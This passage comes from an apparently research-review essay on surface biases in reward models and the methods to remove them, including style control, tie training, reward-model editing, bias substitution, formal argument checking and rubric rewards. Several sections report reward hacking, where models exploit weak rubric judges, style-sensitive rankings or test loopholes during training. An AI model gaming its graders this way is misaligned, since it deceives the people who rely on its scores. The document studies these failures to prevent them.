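A similar pair of models suggests that tuning for votes can affect style. In April 2025, Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick in Chatbot Arena that it described as "optimized for conversationality". That version ranked second, while the public version later ranked 32nd. Findeis and colleagues found that the arena version wrote longer answers than the public one, with more formatting, more emojis and a friendlier tone. This fits the by-product view, but Meta has not explained exactly how it made the arena version, so some of the difference could come from other training or from hidden instructions.

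If preference training had made language models use many anecdotes, these should appear in ordinary conversations. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) looked for persuasive techniques in 6,000 conversations between five language models and simulated users. The conversations began with questions from 40 Reddit posts about marketing, politics, mental health and explanations of everyday things. For comparison, the researchers collected the most upvoted human comments on the same posts.

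Models appealed to logic in 68.9% of 7,657 replies, while people did so in 22.6% of 372 comments. People relied more than models on negative emotion (by 10.3 percentage points) and on testimony from non-experts (by 7.8 points). Non-expert testimony is the category closest to anecdote, so current models seem to tell fewer anecdotes than people do.

Reddit's top comments may contain an unusual number of anecdotes, though, because people have experiences to report and the earlier evidence from Reddit suggests that voters there reward anecdotes. A model could use fewer anecdotes than those comments and still use more than it did before preference training.

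An appeal to logic isn't necessarily a good argument either. Speed-limit answer C would presumably count as an appeal to logic because it gives a reason for its conclusion. The high figure shows that models sound reasoned, but not whether their arguments are careful or only convincing imitations of careful argument.

Models offered encouragement in 53.1% of replies about mental health but only 19.6% of replies overall. Qwen3 used positive emotional appeals 11.1 percentage points more often than the five-model average, and Claude Sonnet 4 used logical appeals 9.2 points more often. Poungpeth and colleagues take these differences between models as evidence that training shapes a model's style of persuasion. That seems right, but the companies used different pretraining data as well as different preference labels. When the researchers explicitly told the models to be persuasive, logical appeals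 rose further, to 77.4% of replies, so a prompt alone can also change the style.

Bakhshi (2026), in *Saying More Than They Know*, tried to measure whether models use more rhetoric than their evidence justifies. The study compared 75 essays each by experts, by non-experts and by language models. A language model marked rhetorical devices, such as groups of three parallel phrases, and two kinds of hedging. Genuine hedges, such as "may" or "some studies suggest", tie a claim to a degree of certainty or a source of evidence. Performed hedges merely sound thoughtful, for example by remarking on how complex an issue is. The score for each essay is

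divergence = (rhetorical devices × performed hedges) / (genuine hedges + 1),

with each quantity counted per sentence. It averaged 0.017 for language models, 0.012 for non-experts and 0.009 for experts.

The models' high divergence score mostly reflects their hedging, not ornate but empty writing. They used 0.114 performed hedges per sentence, compared with the experts' 0.057, and this difference alone is enough to account for the gap in divergence. The models seem to have used rhetorical devices about as often as the experts overall, though they used nearly twice as many groups of three and fewer than half as many rhetorical questions.

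Genuine hedges hardly affect the score, because the formula adds 1 to a number that is usually about a quarter. More importantly, hedges are only words, so an essay full of "studies suggest" would look well grounded even if no such studies existed. Bakhshi did not systematically check the annotations against human judgments. The rhetorical devices also did not include anecdotes or vivid scenes.

The models' instructions could also have affected the result. They were to write an essay of about 1,500 words that took a clear position, acknowledged a counterargument and engaged honestly with uncertainty. Bakhshi thinks the last requirement reduced empty hedging, but it might have encouraged such hedging instead. The hedging could also come from pretraining, since many writers of published essays call their subject complex.

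Researchers could separate these causes by giving the same prompts to versions of one language model saved after pretraining, after training to imitate sample answers, and after preference training. Some developers of open models publish all three. Counting the anecdotes in each version's answers and having experts check the arguments would show whether preference training adds anecdotes and whether the reasoning gets worse as it does.

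## Can surface bias be removed from the reward?

Developers can weaken a reward model's surface biases by adjusting for style when they analyze comparisons, changing the training data, or editing the finished reward model. These methods have reduced preferences for length, jargon, vagueness and confident wording, though often with drawbacks. None of the methods described here targets a preference for anecdotes, which would be harder to correct because an anecdote may be decoration in one answer and the best evidence in another.

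### Adjusting for style in the comparison

Chatbot Arena ranks language models by fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to visitors' votes, which gives each model a strength score. A model can climb this ranking by writing long, heavily formatted answers. To correct for this, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, add style to the formula:

P(A wins) = sigmoid(strength of A − strength of B + γ × style difference).

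The full version has a separate γ for length, headers, bold text and lists. For length, the style difference is based on

(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B),

so the gap between 20 and 40 tokens counts as 0.33, but the gap between 500 and 520 counts as only 0.02. With these terms included, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose. Length mattered much more than formatting.

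*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) fits a similar formula to an LLM judge's choices, then sets the length difference to zero to estimate which answer would have won at equal length. The adjustment raised the correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking and Chatbot Arena's from 0.94 to 0.98.

Both methods correct a ranking of language models, not a reward. A developer could include the same terms when training a reward model and leave them out when scoring answers. But the style terms would also capture any real quality that tends to accompany style. Li and colleagues give the example of step-by-step reasoning, which may make an answer both longer and better. Arena's *Sentiment Control*, which extends the method to emotional tone, likewise acknowledges that positive answers may also be better. A term for anecdotes would take credit away from writers who tell more stories because they know the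 subject better.

### Changing the training data

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried counterfactual data augmentation, which adds artificial answer pairs to the training data to teach a reward model not to favor a feature. They started with pairs in which neither answer had the feature, then used GPT-4o to rewrite the losing answer to include it, keeping the original winner as the preferred answer. They then fine-tuned reward models on these new pairs and ordinary pairs from Chatbot Arena.

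Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between the models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Scores on RewardBench, a general test, barely changed. But nearly all the improvement in miscalibration came from two features.

| Feature | Change in miscalibration (points) |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 |
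| List formatting | +4.7 |

Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the two increases to overcorrection, because the reward models had not favored lists or sycophancy more than people did. The design makes overcorrection likely because the feature appears only in the rejected answer of each new pair, so a reward model can fit these pairs by penalizing the feature everywhere. If developers used this method on the speed-limit answers, they would add pairs in which A beats D but none in which B beats C.

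Tie training avoids this problem. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger et al., 2026) analyzes how preference training comes to rely on a surface feature, which can happen because the feature is more common in winning answers or because it is correlated with real differences in quality. Both are properties of the data as a whole, so collecting more data of the same kind doesn't help.

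Their remedy is to add ties, which are pairs of equally good answers that differ only in surface features, and to choose each winner at random. A reward model predicts these coin tosses best by giving both answers the same reward, so any reward for the feature makes its predictions worse. In the simplest case of their analysis, where the feature is unrelated to quality, its weight in the reward is proportional to

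m / (v + t).

Here m is the average amount by which winners exceed losers on the feature, v is the average squared difference in the feature within ordinary pairs, and t is the amount the ties add to v. If there is one tie per ordinary pair, with differences of the same typical size, t equals v and the weight on the feature halves. Three ties per ordinary pair reduce it to a quarter of its original value. The weight on quality stays the same.

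*Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better* describes a test in which a small language model chose between two hotels. In the training data, relevant features, such as ratings, were correlated with irrelevant ones, such as street numbers. When this correlation was removed or reversed, the model did poorly after ordinary preference training and much better after tie training.

Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) show in *Selective Tie Learning* that the effect of a tie depends on tanh(g / 2), where g is the reward gap the model currently assigns to the two answers. If the differences between the answers are otherwise alike, a tie with a gap of 2 has more than seven times the effect of one with a gap of 0.2. Selecting ties this way reduced reliance on surface features about as much as random selection did, but with fewer ties.

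*Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) labels the answer with less of the favored style as the winner of every tie, then weights the ties so that winners no longer have more of that style on average. This doesn't remove the effect of a correlation between style and quality, and it requires a stronger assumption about the data than random labels do.

Developers can also change how much each existing training pair counts. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) estimated how each pair affected a reward model's errors on RM-Bench, then reweighted the pairs and retrained the model. In the benchmark's Easy pairs, the better answer is longer or more formatted, while in its Hard pairs the worse answer is. Accuracy on Hard pairs rose from 42.4% to 56.6%, but accuracy on Easy pairs fell from 87.6% to 73.6%, and overall accuracy hardly changed. The researchers intended this trade-off. A more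 detailed target raised overall accuracy by 1.7 points but lowered the score on another benchmark by 4.3 points.

The same distinction applies to illustration. B against C is an Easy pair because the better answer has the scene, and A against D is a Hard pair because the worse answer has it. A repair tested only on pairs like A and D could pass the test by making the reward model dislike scenes.

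### Editing a trained reward model

Mechanistic reward shaping changes a reward model's internal state without retraining it. Let h be that state, written as a list of numbers. Fein and colleagues averaged h over verbose answers and over concise ones, subtracted one average from the other, and scaled the result to length 1. This gives a direction, p, that represents verbosity. They then replaced h with

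h − α(p · h)p,

which removes the part of h that lies along p. Setting α to 1 removes all of it.

The length direction was built from math answers, but it also worked on other material. On RewardBench 2, the correlation between length and reward for the older model DeBERTa fell from 0.61 to 0.07. Average accuracy for the five reward models fell slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. When the models chose among 64 answers to each math problem, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%.

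A similar edit made reward models penalize hedging less. Its effect on confidence ratings varied more. With α at 1, the correlation between preferred confidence and correctness rose from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B but fell from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B. The edit apparently removed useful information from Skywork-Llama-8B's preference for confidence.

The method failed on sycophancy. Fein and colleagues could not lower the reward for agreeing with wrong suggestions without also lowering it for agreeing with right ones, or causing some other problem. Anecdotes may be more like sycophancy than like length, because an anecdote is good when it supports the claim, just as agreement is good when the user is right.

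Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, edit individual neurons instead. They find the neurons whose activity correlates most strongly with length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text or words repeated from the prompt. They then hold these neurons, less than 2% of the total, at their median values.

They compared this method with subtracting 0.001 points per character, using two reward models, GRM and FsfairX. The table shows the changes in RM-Bench accuracy, in percentage points.

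| Reward model and repair | Easy pairs | Hard pairs | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRM, neuron edit | −0.5 | +1.9 | +0.6 |
| GRM, length penalty | −2.7 | +5.6 | +1.0 |
| FsfairX, neuron edit | +0.5 | −0.8 | −0.1 |
| FsfairX, length penalty | −6.0 | +9.7 | +1.7 |

Shinoda and colleagues emphasize that their neuron edit avoids the trade-offs of a length penalty. That is partly because the edit changes little, and the crude penalty improved overall accuracy more. The edit looks better in some training results. When the team used GRM to choose training pairs for Llama-3-8B, the trained model's win rate against a reference model was 50% with the edit and 40% with the length penalty. After adjustment for length, however, the penalty did slightly better, with 44% to the edit's 42%.

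### Choosing a correction for each dataset

Biases vary between reward models and between types of question, so a fixed correction may target the wrong bias. BiasReducer, which Liu and colleagues introduced in September 2026, selects corrections for each new dataset. It works on the final layer of a reward model, which multiplies its input, h, by a list of weights, w, to produce the reward.

1. *Learn to recognize the features.* A small neural network learns to detect seven features, including length, confidence and sycophancy, from natural differences between answers and from controlled rewrites.
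2. *Prepare an edit for each feature.* For each feature, the method finds a direction C along which h varies with the feature, and reduces the final layer's weight in that direction:

   new w = w − λ × (w · C) / (C · C) × C.

It chooses the strength, λ, that changes rewards the most without lowering accuracy on ordinary preference pairs by more than a set amount.
3. *Choose edits for the new dataset.* It ranks the features by how strongly the rewards vary with them and by how much each edit would change the rewards, then combines up to four edits. This step needs answers and their rewards, but no preference labels.

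Across five reward models, average accuracy rose from 52.5% to 60.8% on RM-Bench's Hard pairs, from 32.8% to 50.8% on pairs from Chatbot Arena in which style conflicts with people's preferences, and from 67.0% to 73.9% on the benchmark by Zhou and colleagues. All three tests focus on cases where a surface feature favors the worse answer, so a reward model that had only learned to penalize these features would also score higher.

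The training results are more reassuring. Liu and colleagues trained the language model Qwen3-4B once with the original reward model and once with the edited one, and had Claude Sonnet 5 grade the answers. The average answer grew from 274 to 331 words with the original reward model, but only to 285 with the edited one. The answers from the edited version also scored higher on quality (4.53 against 4.29 out of 10). With a second language model, quality was the same, but the edited reward model led to less padding and sycophancy.

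### Does the bias just move elsewhere?

Lamparth and colleagues argue that correcting one bias can strengthen another, which they call reward bias substitution. Their argument runs as follows.

1. Surface features are correlated with each other, and each is partly a sign of real quality.
2. Researchers usually test a repair on a fixed set of answers, to check that the reward no longer depends on the targeted feature.
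3. Training then moves the language model toward answers that the repaired reward scores highly, and these may differ greatly from the answers in the test.
4. Other surface features still earn reward, so the model may develop those instead.
5. Therefore, a repair can pass its test and still replace one bias with another.

A simple case shows how this works. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features that follow bell curves in the starting model's answers. Under the formula for ideal training given earlier, removing a weight w on length changes average confidence by

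−w × (covariance of length and confidence) / β.

Suppose length and confidence are both measured in standard deviations, and w and β are both 0.5. If longer answers tend to be less confident, with a covariance of −0.2, removing the reward for length raises confidence by 0.2 standard deviations. If the covariance is +0.2, removing it lowers confidence by the same amount. The covariance depends on the language model being trained, so you can't tell from a test on other models' answers which will happen.

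Lamparth and colleagues prove more generally that the same repair, with identical test results, can lead to four different outcomes depending on the starting model. It may succeed, succeed while strengthening another bias, strengthen another bias with no gain in quality, or overcorrect and make answers worse. This holds even if the researchers know the true quality of every answer in the test.

They also produced the problem in practice by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with rewards from Skywork-Llama-8B, minus a penalty of up to 8 points per 100 tokens. With the largest penalty, average length was 170 tokens instead of 204. The model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty caused neither change.

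The experiment clearly shows that a length penalty can do harm. It is weaker evidence that optimization moved from length to confidence. Confidence rose only slightly, and accuracy may have fallen because shorter answers left out useful reasoning. The penalty was also severe. Cutting 34 tokens raised the score by 2.7 points, slightly more than false details did with the same reward model in the experiment by Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy.

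The evidence on sycophancy is weaker still. Eight language models replied to Reddit users who had asked whether they were in the wrong and had been blamed by other users. Replies that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, so a length penalty could favor them. But sycophancy did not change significantly in the training experiment. In Shinoda and colleagues' results, penalizing length in GRM's rewards raised the average number of exclamation marks in a trained model's answers from 0.50 to 0.66, which is a small sign of substitution.

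A published length correction also did worse than its test suggested. Lamparth and colleagues found that it reduced the average correlation between length and reward from 0.32 to 0.04 across a whole set of prompts. But best-of-n sampling compares answers to the same prompt, and among those, four of the five reward models ended up favoring shorter answers. None of the 30 papers they surveyed reported enough evidence to rule out substitution, though the repairs in those papers may still have worked.

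Researchers should test a repaired reward by optimizing against it, using best-of-n sampling or a short period of training, with at least two different starting models. They should measure changes in quality, length, confidence and sycophancy, and report whether the repair changed the overall scale of the rewards, because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. Liu and colleagues come close to this standard, but they did not measure confidence after training.

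Such a test can rule out substitution only among the features it measures. If nobody counts anecdotes, a penalty on lists could produce more anecdotes without anyone noticing. A penalty on anecdotes could produce more unsourced statistics, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that language models told to emphasize facts got more of them wrong.

### A flat penalty on illustration

Suppose developers find a reward model's average bonus for illustration and subtract it. The table uses the invented rewards from the proposed experiment, where a scene adds b = 1.5, good reasoning adds c = 1, and having both adds a further d = −0.3.

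| Answer | Original reward | Minus 1 for a scene | Minus 1.5 for a scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: well reasoned, plain | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| B: well reasoned, illustrated | 4.2 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| C: badly reasoned, plain | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| D: badly reasoned, illustrated | 3.5 | 2.5 | 2.0 |

Subtracting the full 1.5 points puts D level with C, as it should be. But it also puts B below A, although B's scene is a helpful one. A penalty of 1 point gives a better order, with B first, then A, then D. In general, a penalty k produces this order only if

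b − c < k < b + d,

which here means between 0.5 and 1.2. If c + d is zero or less, no such penalty exists. In that case, the reward model gives no credit for good reasoning in illustrated answers, so B can never score higher than D.

A penalty that works for these answers may also fail on another question. Suppose one answer cites a bus route that refutes "a lower limit always slows the buses", while another merely denies the claim. If the reward model scores the first answer 0.8 points higher, a 1-point penalty ranks the answer without evidence first. A length penalty is crude too, but a writer can often cut words and keep the argument, whereas cutting the example here would remove the argument.

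### What a conditional penalty would need to know

A better rule would penalize an illustration only to the extent that it does no useful work. Let u be its usefulness, from 0 to 1. The penalty is then

1.5 × (1 − u).

If B's scene has a usefulness u of 1 and D's has 0, the rewards are 4.2 for B, 3.0 for A, and 2.0 for both C and D. To estimate u, a judge would need to know whether the example decorates, explains or supports the argument. If the example is meant as evidence, the judge would also need answers to the critical questions for argument from example. The judge would have to check the reasoning around the example too, because D's scene illustrates a step that fails.

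The rule tolerates some error by the judge, since D falls below A as long as the judge rates the usefulness of D's scene below two thirds. But a judge that mistakes relevance for support could easily rate the scene higher, and D would stay ahead of A.

Developers could instead put these judgments into the training data. Experts could mark C and D as a tie, B as better than A, and A as better than D. The tie would train the reward model not to raise a score just because an answer contains a scene, and the preference for B over A would train it to reward a scene that helps. Removing a single "contains a scene" direction could not separate these cases because it would affect the scores of B and D in much the same way.

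Marking C and D as a tie could also mean overruling readers who prefer D. Moya and colleagues accept this for any feature that developers decide should not affect the reward. When the feature is illustration, someone has to make that decision separately for each pair, and for this pair they have to notice that D's conclusion doesn't follow.

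## Can the argument itself be rewarded?

A reward that depended only on the argument would give speed-limit answers C and D the same low score, because both make the same faulty inference. Developers would then need no separate penalty for scenes. To compute such a reward, they would have to separate the argument from the surrounding prose and check it. A computer can reliably check an argument once someone has translated it into formal logic. For everyday arguments, current methods can find a missing premise, but a language model still has to judge whether that premise is plausible, and models in training have learned to exploit such judgments.

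### Checking proofs by computer

Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. *VeriLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used Lean to train language models on logic problems. One problem lists facts about a man called Elian, including that he appreciates culture, and rules that connect those facts. The model must decide whether the statement "Elian has bad taste" is true, false or unknown. The method has four steps.

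1. *Translate the problem.* The premises and the statement become Lean code.
2. *Argue for each verdict.* The model writes separate reasoning for "true", "false" and "unknown". It can back "true" with a Lean proof of the statement and "false" with a proof of its negation.
3. *Reward the whole response.* The model earns this reward for a correct final answer in the right format.
4. *Reward each piece of reasoning.* Each piece earns credit for a correct verdict, for a proof that Lean accepts, and for agreement between the verdict, the proof and the final answer. This reward affects only the text that earned it.

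If the model correctly labels the statement true but its proof fails, an ordinary reward for correct answers would still give it full credit. Here, the reasoning for "true" gets credit for its verdict but none for its proof or its consistency. Scoring answers like C and D requires this kind of distinction between verdict and argument, since a city may be right to lower its limit even if their argument for it is bad.

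The table shows average accuracy on six sets of problems for the language model Qwen3-8B. In the last row, the model could also revise a failed proof up to three times, using Lean's error messages.

| Set-up | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original problems, no training | 80.7% |
| Problems translated into Lean, no training | 90.0% |
| Translation and training with random rewards | 91.9% |
| Translation and training with rewards for the whole response | 92.7% |
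| The same, plus rewards for each piece of reasoning | 93.7% |
| The same, plus proof revision | 96.5% |

Translation helped most. Rewarding correct answers gave accuracy only 0.8 points higher than random rewards did, a difference of about 13 questions out of 1,700, which could be due to chance. When Chen and colleagues swapped the rewards for the "true" and "false" reasoning, accuracy fell to 72.8%, which is better evidence that the model learns from the separate rewards.

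The researchers kept only problems that passed Lean's checks after translation, and required a successful proof for every problem with a true or false answer. We can therefore conclude little from their results about arguments that resist translation. A successful proof doesn't show that the translation was faithful. If a translator turned "drivers may slow down" into "drivers will slow down", Lean would check the wrong argument. A proof may also exist even when an attempt to find one fails.

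For the speed-limit answers, Lean could confirm the energy comparison in A and B, but not that most drivers would comply with the new limit.

### Rebuilding an everyday argument

Ryu and colleagues built a system called GAAR that turns ordinary prose into a list of premises and a conclusion.

1. *Look for fallacies.* A language model notes any that it finds.
2. *Rebuild the argument.* The model lists the premises, including unstated ones, and the conclusion.
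3. *Translate the list into formal logic.*
4. *Test whether it is valid.* A solver checks whether the premises guarantee the conclusion, and removes any premise that no proof needs.
5. *Translate the result back into English.*
6. *Compare it with the original.* A judge checks that the list is accurate, complete and free of unnecessary premises. If it isn't, the system returns to step 2 with feedback.

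The system skips the validity test for formal fallacies, such as "If it is snowing, it is cold; it is cold; so it is snowing", because a faithful reconstruction of such an argument should be invalid.

Applying the same steps by hand to the central argument of answer D, the badly reasoned answer with a scene, gives this list.

1. Drivers who ignore the speed limit cause most of the serious crashes.
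2. *Unstated:* Drivers who ignore the current limit would obey a limit of 30 km/h.
3. So if the city cuts the limit to 30, these drivers will slow to 30.
4. *Unstated:* If the drivers who cause most of the serious crashes slow to 30, serious crashes will become rare.
5. So if the city cuts the limit to 30, serious crashes will become rare.

The list omits the school gate and the parents because no step depends on them. Answer C produces the same list, so a reward based on the list could not favor Answer D for its scene.

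However, the list is valid because premise 2 fills the gap in the reasoning, so C and D would both pass the validity test. Ryu and colleagues work through a similar example, an argument that a society which allows contraception should also allow abortion. The system labels it a false equivalence, but the final reconstruction is valid, because one premise states that if the two are relevantly similar and society allows one, it should allow the other. A critic can now see which premise to dispute, but the validity test does not determine whether that premise is true.

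The premises are therefore more useful than the test result. In the 3,175 arguments the team reconstructed, about 41% of the premises were unstated, and a hurried reader could easily miss one of those.

The reconstructions seem fairly reliable. A human expert found that 207 of 209 translations into logic were correct, and agreed with 89.5% of the judge's decisions about which of two reconstructions was more faithful. But the elaborate procedure may not be necessary for faithfulness. When GPT-5.2 reconstructed arguments from a single prompt at its highest reasoning level, the judge preferred its version in 48.8% of comparisons that were not ties, although only 80.8% of its reconstructions were valid.

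The team used GAAR to produce training data rather than to compute a reward. Models trained first on the reconstructions and then on data from seven tests of argument and reasoning did better on all seven than models trained only on the tests' data. For Qwen3-8B-Base, the gains ranged from 0.3 to 8.2 points. Reconstructions of fallacious arguments made the results worse, so the researchers left them out. They think this happened because the tests contain few fallacies, but it is discouraging for a method that would need to teach models to recognize bad arguments.

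The fallacy labels would also be an unreliable reward on their own. In *Large Language Models Are Better Logical Fallacy Reasoners* (Jeong, Jang and Park, 2025), models wrote a counterargument, an explanation and a statement of the argument's goal, turned these into questions, and ranked the questions by confidence. This raised GPT-4's accuracy at naming fallacies from 18% to 78% on news about climate change, but only from 40% to 49% on a collection of educational examples. Newer models may do better, but a developer would need to know whether a new set of arguments is more like the climate news or the educational examples.

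### Scoring the missing premise

An argument graph can represent how strongly an objection weakens an argument. Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation*, trained language models to judge claims with such graphs. One model writes arguments for and against a claim, and another gives each argument a base score from 0 to 1. A fixed formula then combines the scores. Several arguments on the same side, with scores x₁ to xₖ, have a combined force of

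1 − (1 − x₁) × (1 − x₂) × … × (1 − xₖ).

Let S be the combined force of the supporting arguments, T the combined force of the opposing ones, and b the base score of whatever they support or oppose. Its final strength is

b + (1 − b) × (S − T) if S is larger, and b × (1 − (T − S)) if T is larger.

The claim starts with a neutral strength of 0.5. The system labels it true if its final strength is at least 2/3, false if it is at most 1/3, and uncertain in between.

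The formula can be applied to the speed-limit answers. Each answer gives one argument that a limit of 30 km/h would reduce serious crashes, and each argument faces one objection. The objection to C and D is that drivers who ignore the current limit have no new reason to obey a lower one, which attacks the premise both answers leave out. The objection to A is that some drivers might not comply. The base scores are invented, on the assumption that D's scene impresses the scorer.

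| Answer | Base score of its argument | Base score of the objection | Argument's strength after the objection | Claim's strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: well reasoned, plain | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.42 | 0.71 |
| C: badly reasoned, plain | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.06 | 0.53 |
| D: badly reasoned, illustrated | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.54 |

For D, the objection reduces the argument's strength to 0.8 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.08. The claim's strength is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.08 = 0.54, which counts as uncertain. Without the objections, D would have ranked first at 0.90, followed by A at 0.85 and C at 0.80. The objections move A to first place and reduce the advantage D's scene gives it over C from 0.10 to 0.01.

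This happens only if the system generates the right objection and scores it high enough. If the scorer rates the objection to D at only 0.3, the claim's strength rises to 0.78, and D beats A again.

Freedman and colleagues use simpler graphs, in which every argument supports or opposes the claim directly. In such a graph, D's argument and the objection to it would give the claim a strength of 0.5 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.45. This is slightly below neutral because the graph would treat a flaw in one argument for the claim as evidence against the claim.

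The formula also rewards quantity. Five supporting arguments that each score 0.3 have a combined force of 0.83, more than a single argument that scores 0.8. A model trained on this reward could learn to make one weak point in five ways, although the researchers' prompt asks for unique arguments.

### What the argument graphs reward

In training, the model that writes the arguments earns between −100 and 100 points, depending on how close the claim's strength is to the correct verdict. For a true claim, a strength of 2/3 or more earns 100 points, 0.5 earns 50 and 0 earns −100. The scoring model also learns from the correct verdicts.

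Freedman and colleagues tested the system on 750 claims, split evenly among true, false and uncertain, and on 1,746 real-world claims from a fact-checking dataset. Guessing would score about 33% on both sets, because the first is evenly split and the scores on the second give each verdict equal weight.

| System, based on Qwen3-8B | Evenly split claims | Fact-checking claims |
|---|---|---|
| Direct verdict, untrained | 63.5% | 45.4% |
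| Direct verdict, best trained version | 65.9% | 48.5% |
| Argument graph, untrained | 58.5% | 40.6% |
| Argument graph, trained writer | 59.1% | 42.6% |
| Argument graph, trained scorer | 67.7% | 46.0% |
| Argument graph, both trained | 66.8% | 45.8% |

Training the scorer helped much more than training the writer. With the trained scorer, the graphs were about as accurate as direct verdicts and, unlike direct verdicts, let a reader see which arguments decided the result.

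But the reward is for a correct verdict, and a bad argument can lead to one. The researchers also tested whether the scorers could rank arguments by quality, comparing their rankings with one that GPT-5 had produced and Claude had checked. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the untrained scorer reached 0.88 and the trained scorer in the table only 0.71. Extra training on ranking and on paraphrases raised the trained scorer's agreement to 0.92, but its accuracy on the evenly split claims fell to 58.4%. So at least for this scorer, judging claims correctly and recognizing good arguments were different skills. A reward based only on correct verdicts might score C and D highly whenever their conclusion happened to be true.

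The system also has no access to outside evidence. The researchers excluded claims about what people should do, such as "We should ban lotteries", so their method would have to be extended before it could judge whether a city should cut its speed limit, rather than whether a lower limit would reduce crashes.

### Requiring reasoning before paying a reward

Another approach gives credit for several features of a response and reduces the total if the response contains too little reasoning. Korkmaz and del Rio Chanona (2025), in *Beyond Math, Code, and Logic*, used this approach for tasks such as finding evidence in papers and replying to peer reviewers. Small Llama models first imitated reasoning written by Gemini 2.5 Flash, then trained on the reward

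(weighted sum of four scores) × gate.

The four scores measure whether the answer is correct, whether the reasoning is consistent with the source and the answer, how much of the reasoning can be traced to the source, and whether the format is right. For written replies, "correct" means sharing wording with a reply that a person wrote. The gate is

sigmoid(0.2 × (length of reasoning − minimum length)) × sigmoid(8 × coverage),

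where coverage measures how much the reasoning overlaps with the source.

The gate is lenient. If the reasoning is long enough, a response with no overlap still keeps half its reward, because sigmoid(0) is 0.5. A response with coverage of 0.25 keeps 88%, and one with coverage of 0.5 keeps 98%. More importantly, neither length nor overlap shows that a conclusion follows. Answer C could quote at length from a report that says reckless drivers cause most serious crashes, pass the gate and still make the same mistake.

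The full training made the models much better at most of the tasks. The larger, 3-billion-parameter model did better than OpenAI's o3 at identifying whether authors agreed with their reviewers. But it isn't clear that rewarding consistent reasoning helped. When the researchers removed the consistency score from a smaller model's reward, its accuracy at finding claims rose from 85% to 99%. They suspect that the model was exploiting weaknesses in the tests. That explanation fits one task, where 98% of the examples have the same label and a model can score well by always choosing it. It is less convincing for finding claims, where F1, which is harder to raise this way, also rose from 82 to 95. Removing the correctness score made performance much worse on most tasks.

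### Rubrics and their loopholes

A rubric is a list of criteria that a judge applies to an answer one by one. The reward is usually the total weight of the criteria the answer meets, divided by the total weight of all the criteria. Developers can write any criterion, so they can have the judge check directly whether the reasons support the conclusion.

The table applies an invented rubric to the speed-limit answers, with equal weights.

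| Criterion | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specifies which streets the limit should cover | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gives a reason for the limit | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mentions longer journeys | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Includes a concrete example | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Gives reasons that support the conclusion | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Reward | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

A and D tie, even though a perfect judge graded them. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) identifies this problem with weighted sums, in which an answer can make up for missing a critical criterion by meeting easier ones. Giving the last criterion more weight would put A ahead. A developer could also give no reward unless the reasons support the conclusion, which would put both C and D at 0.

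In practice, the judge also makes mistakes. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise. Reward hacking then means that training increases the bias.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often this happens. They trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, to answer medical and scientific questions. Either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B) graded its answers on each criterion in a rubric. At regular intervals, they took the criteria that the judge had just begun to mark as met and counted how many a panel of three stronger models unanimously judged unmet.

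With the weak judge, the rejected share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. On a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak judge improved at first but later lost a quarter of its gain, while the model trained with the strong judge kept improving.

The judges' mistakes fell into three groups of similar size. In 36% of them, the answer met only part of a criterion. In 35%, the judge gave credit for something the answer didn't state. With answer D, for example, a judge might fill in the premise that drivers obey the new limit and then credit the answer for it. In the other 29%, the judge matched the criterion too loosely, such as by accepting an answer that was merely on the right topic. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong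 one, but in nearly the same proportions.

A better judge does not fix a rubric that leaves something out. Even after training with the strong judge, strong models rated the trained model's answers higher when grading with the rubric, but rated the original model's answers higher when grading without it. Training had made the answers more complete, but less accurate, concise and relevant. Mahmoud and colleagues found that criteria that only require something to be present tended to go with longer answers containing more claims. A criterion that requires "a concrete example" is of this type, so it could produce the habit that the vividness view predicts.

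Developers have tried to close these loopholes. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out randomly chosen criteria at each training step, so the model can't tailor its answers to one fixed list. This may not help when a single criterion matters most. In the invented rubric, D would beat A by 1.0 to 0.75 at every step that left out the criterion about supporting reasons. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs faulty rubrics before training.

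### Judges that write out their reasons

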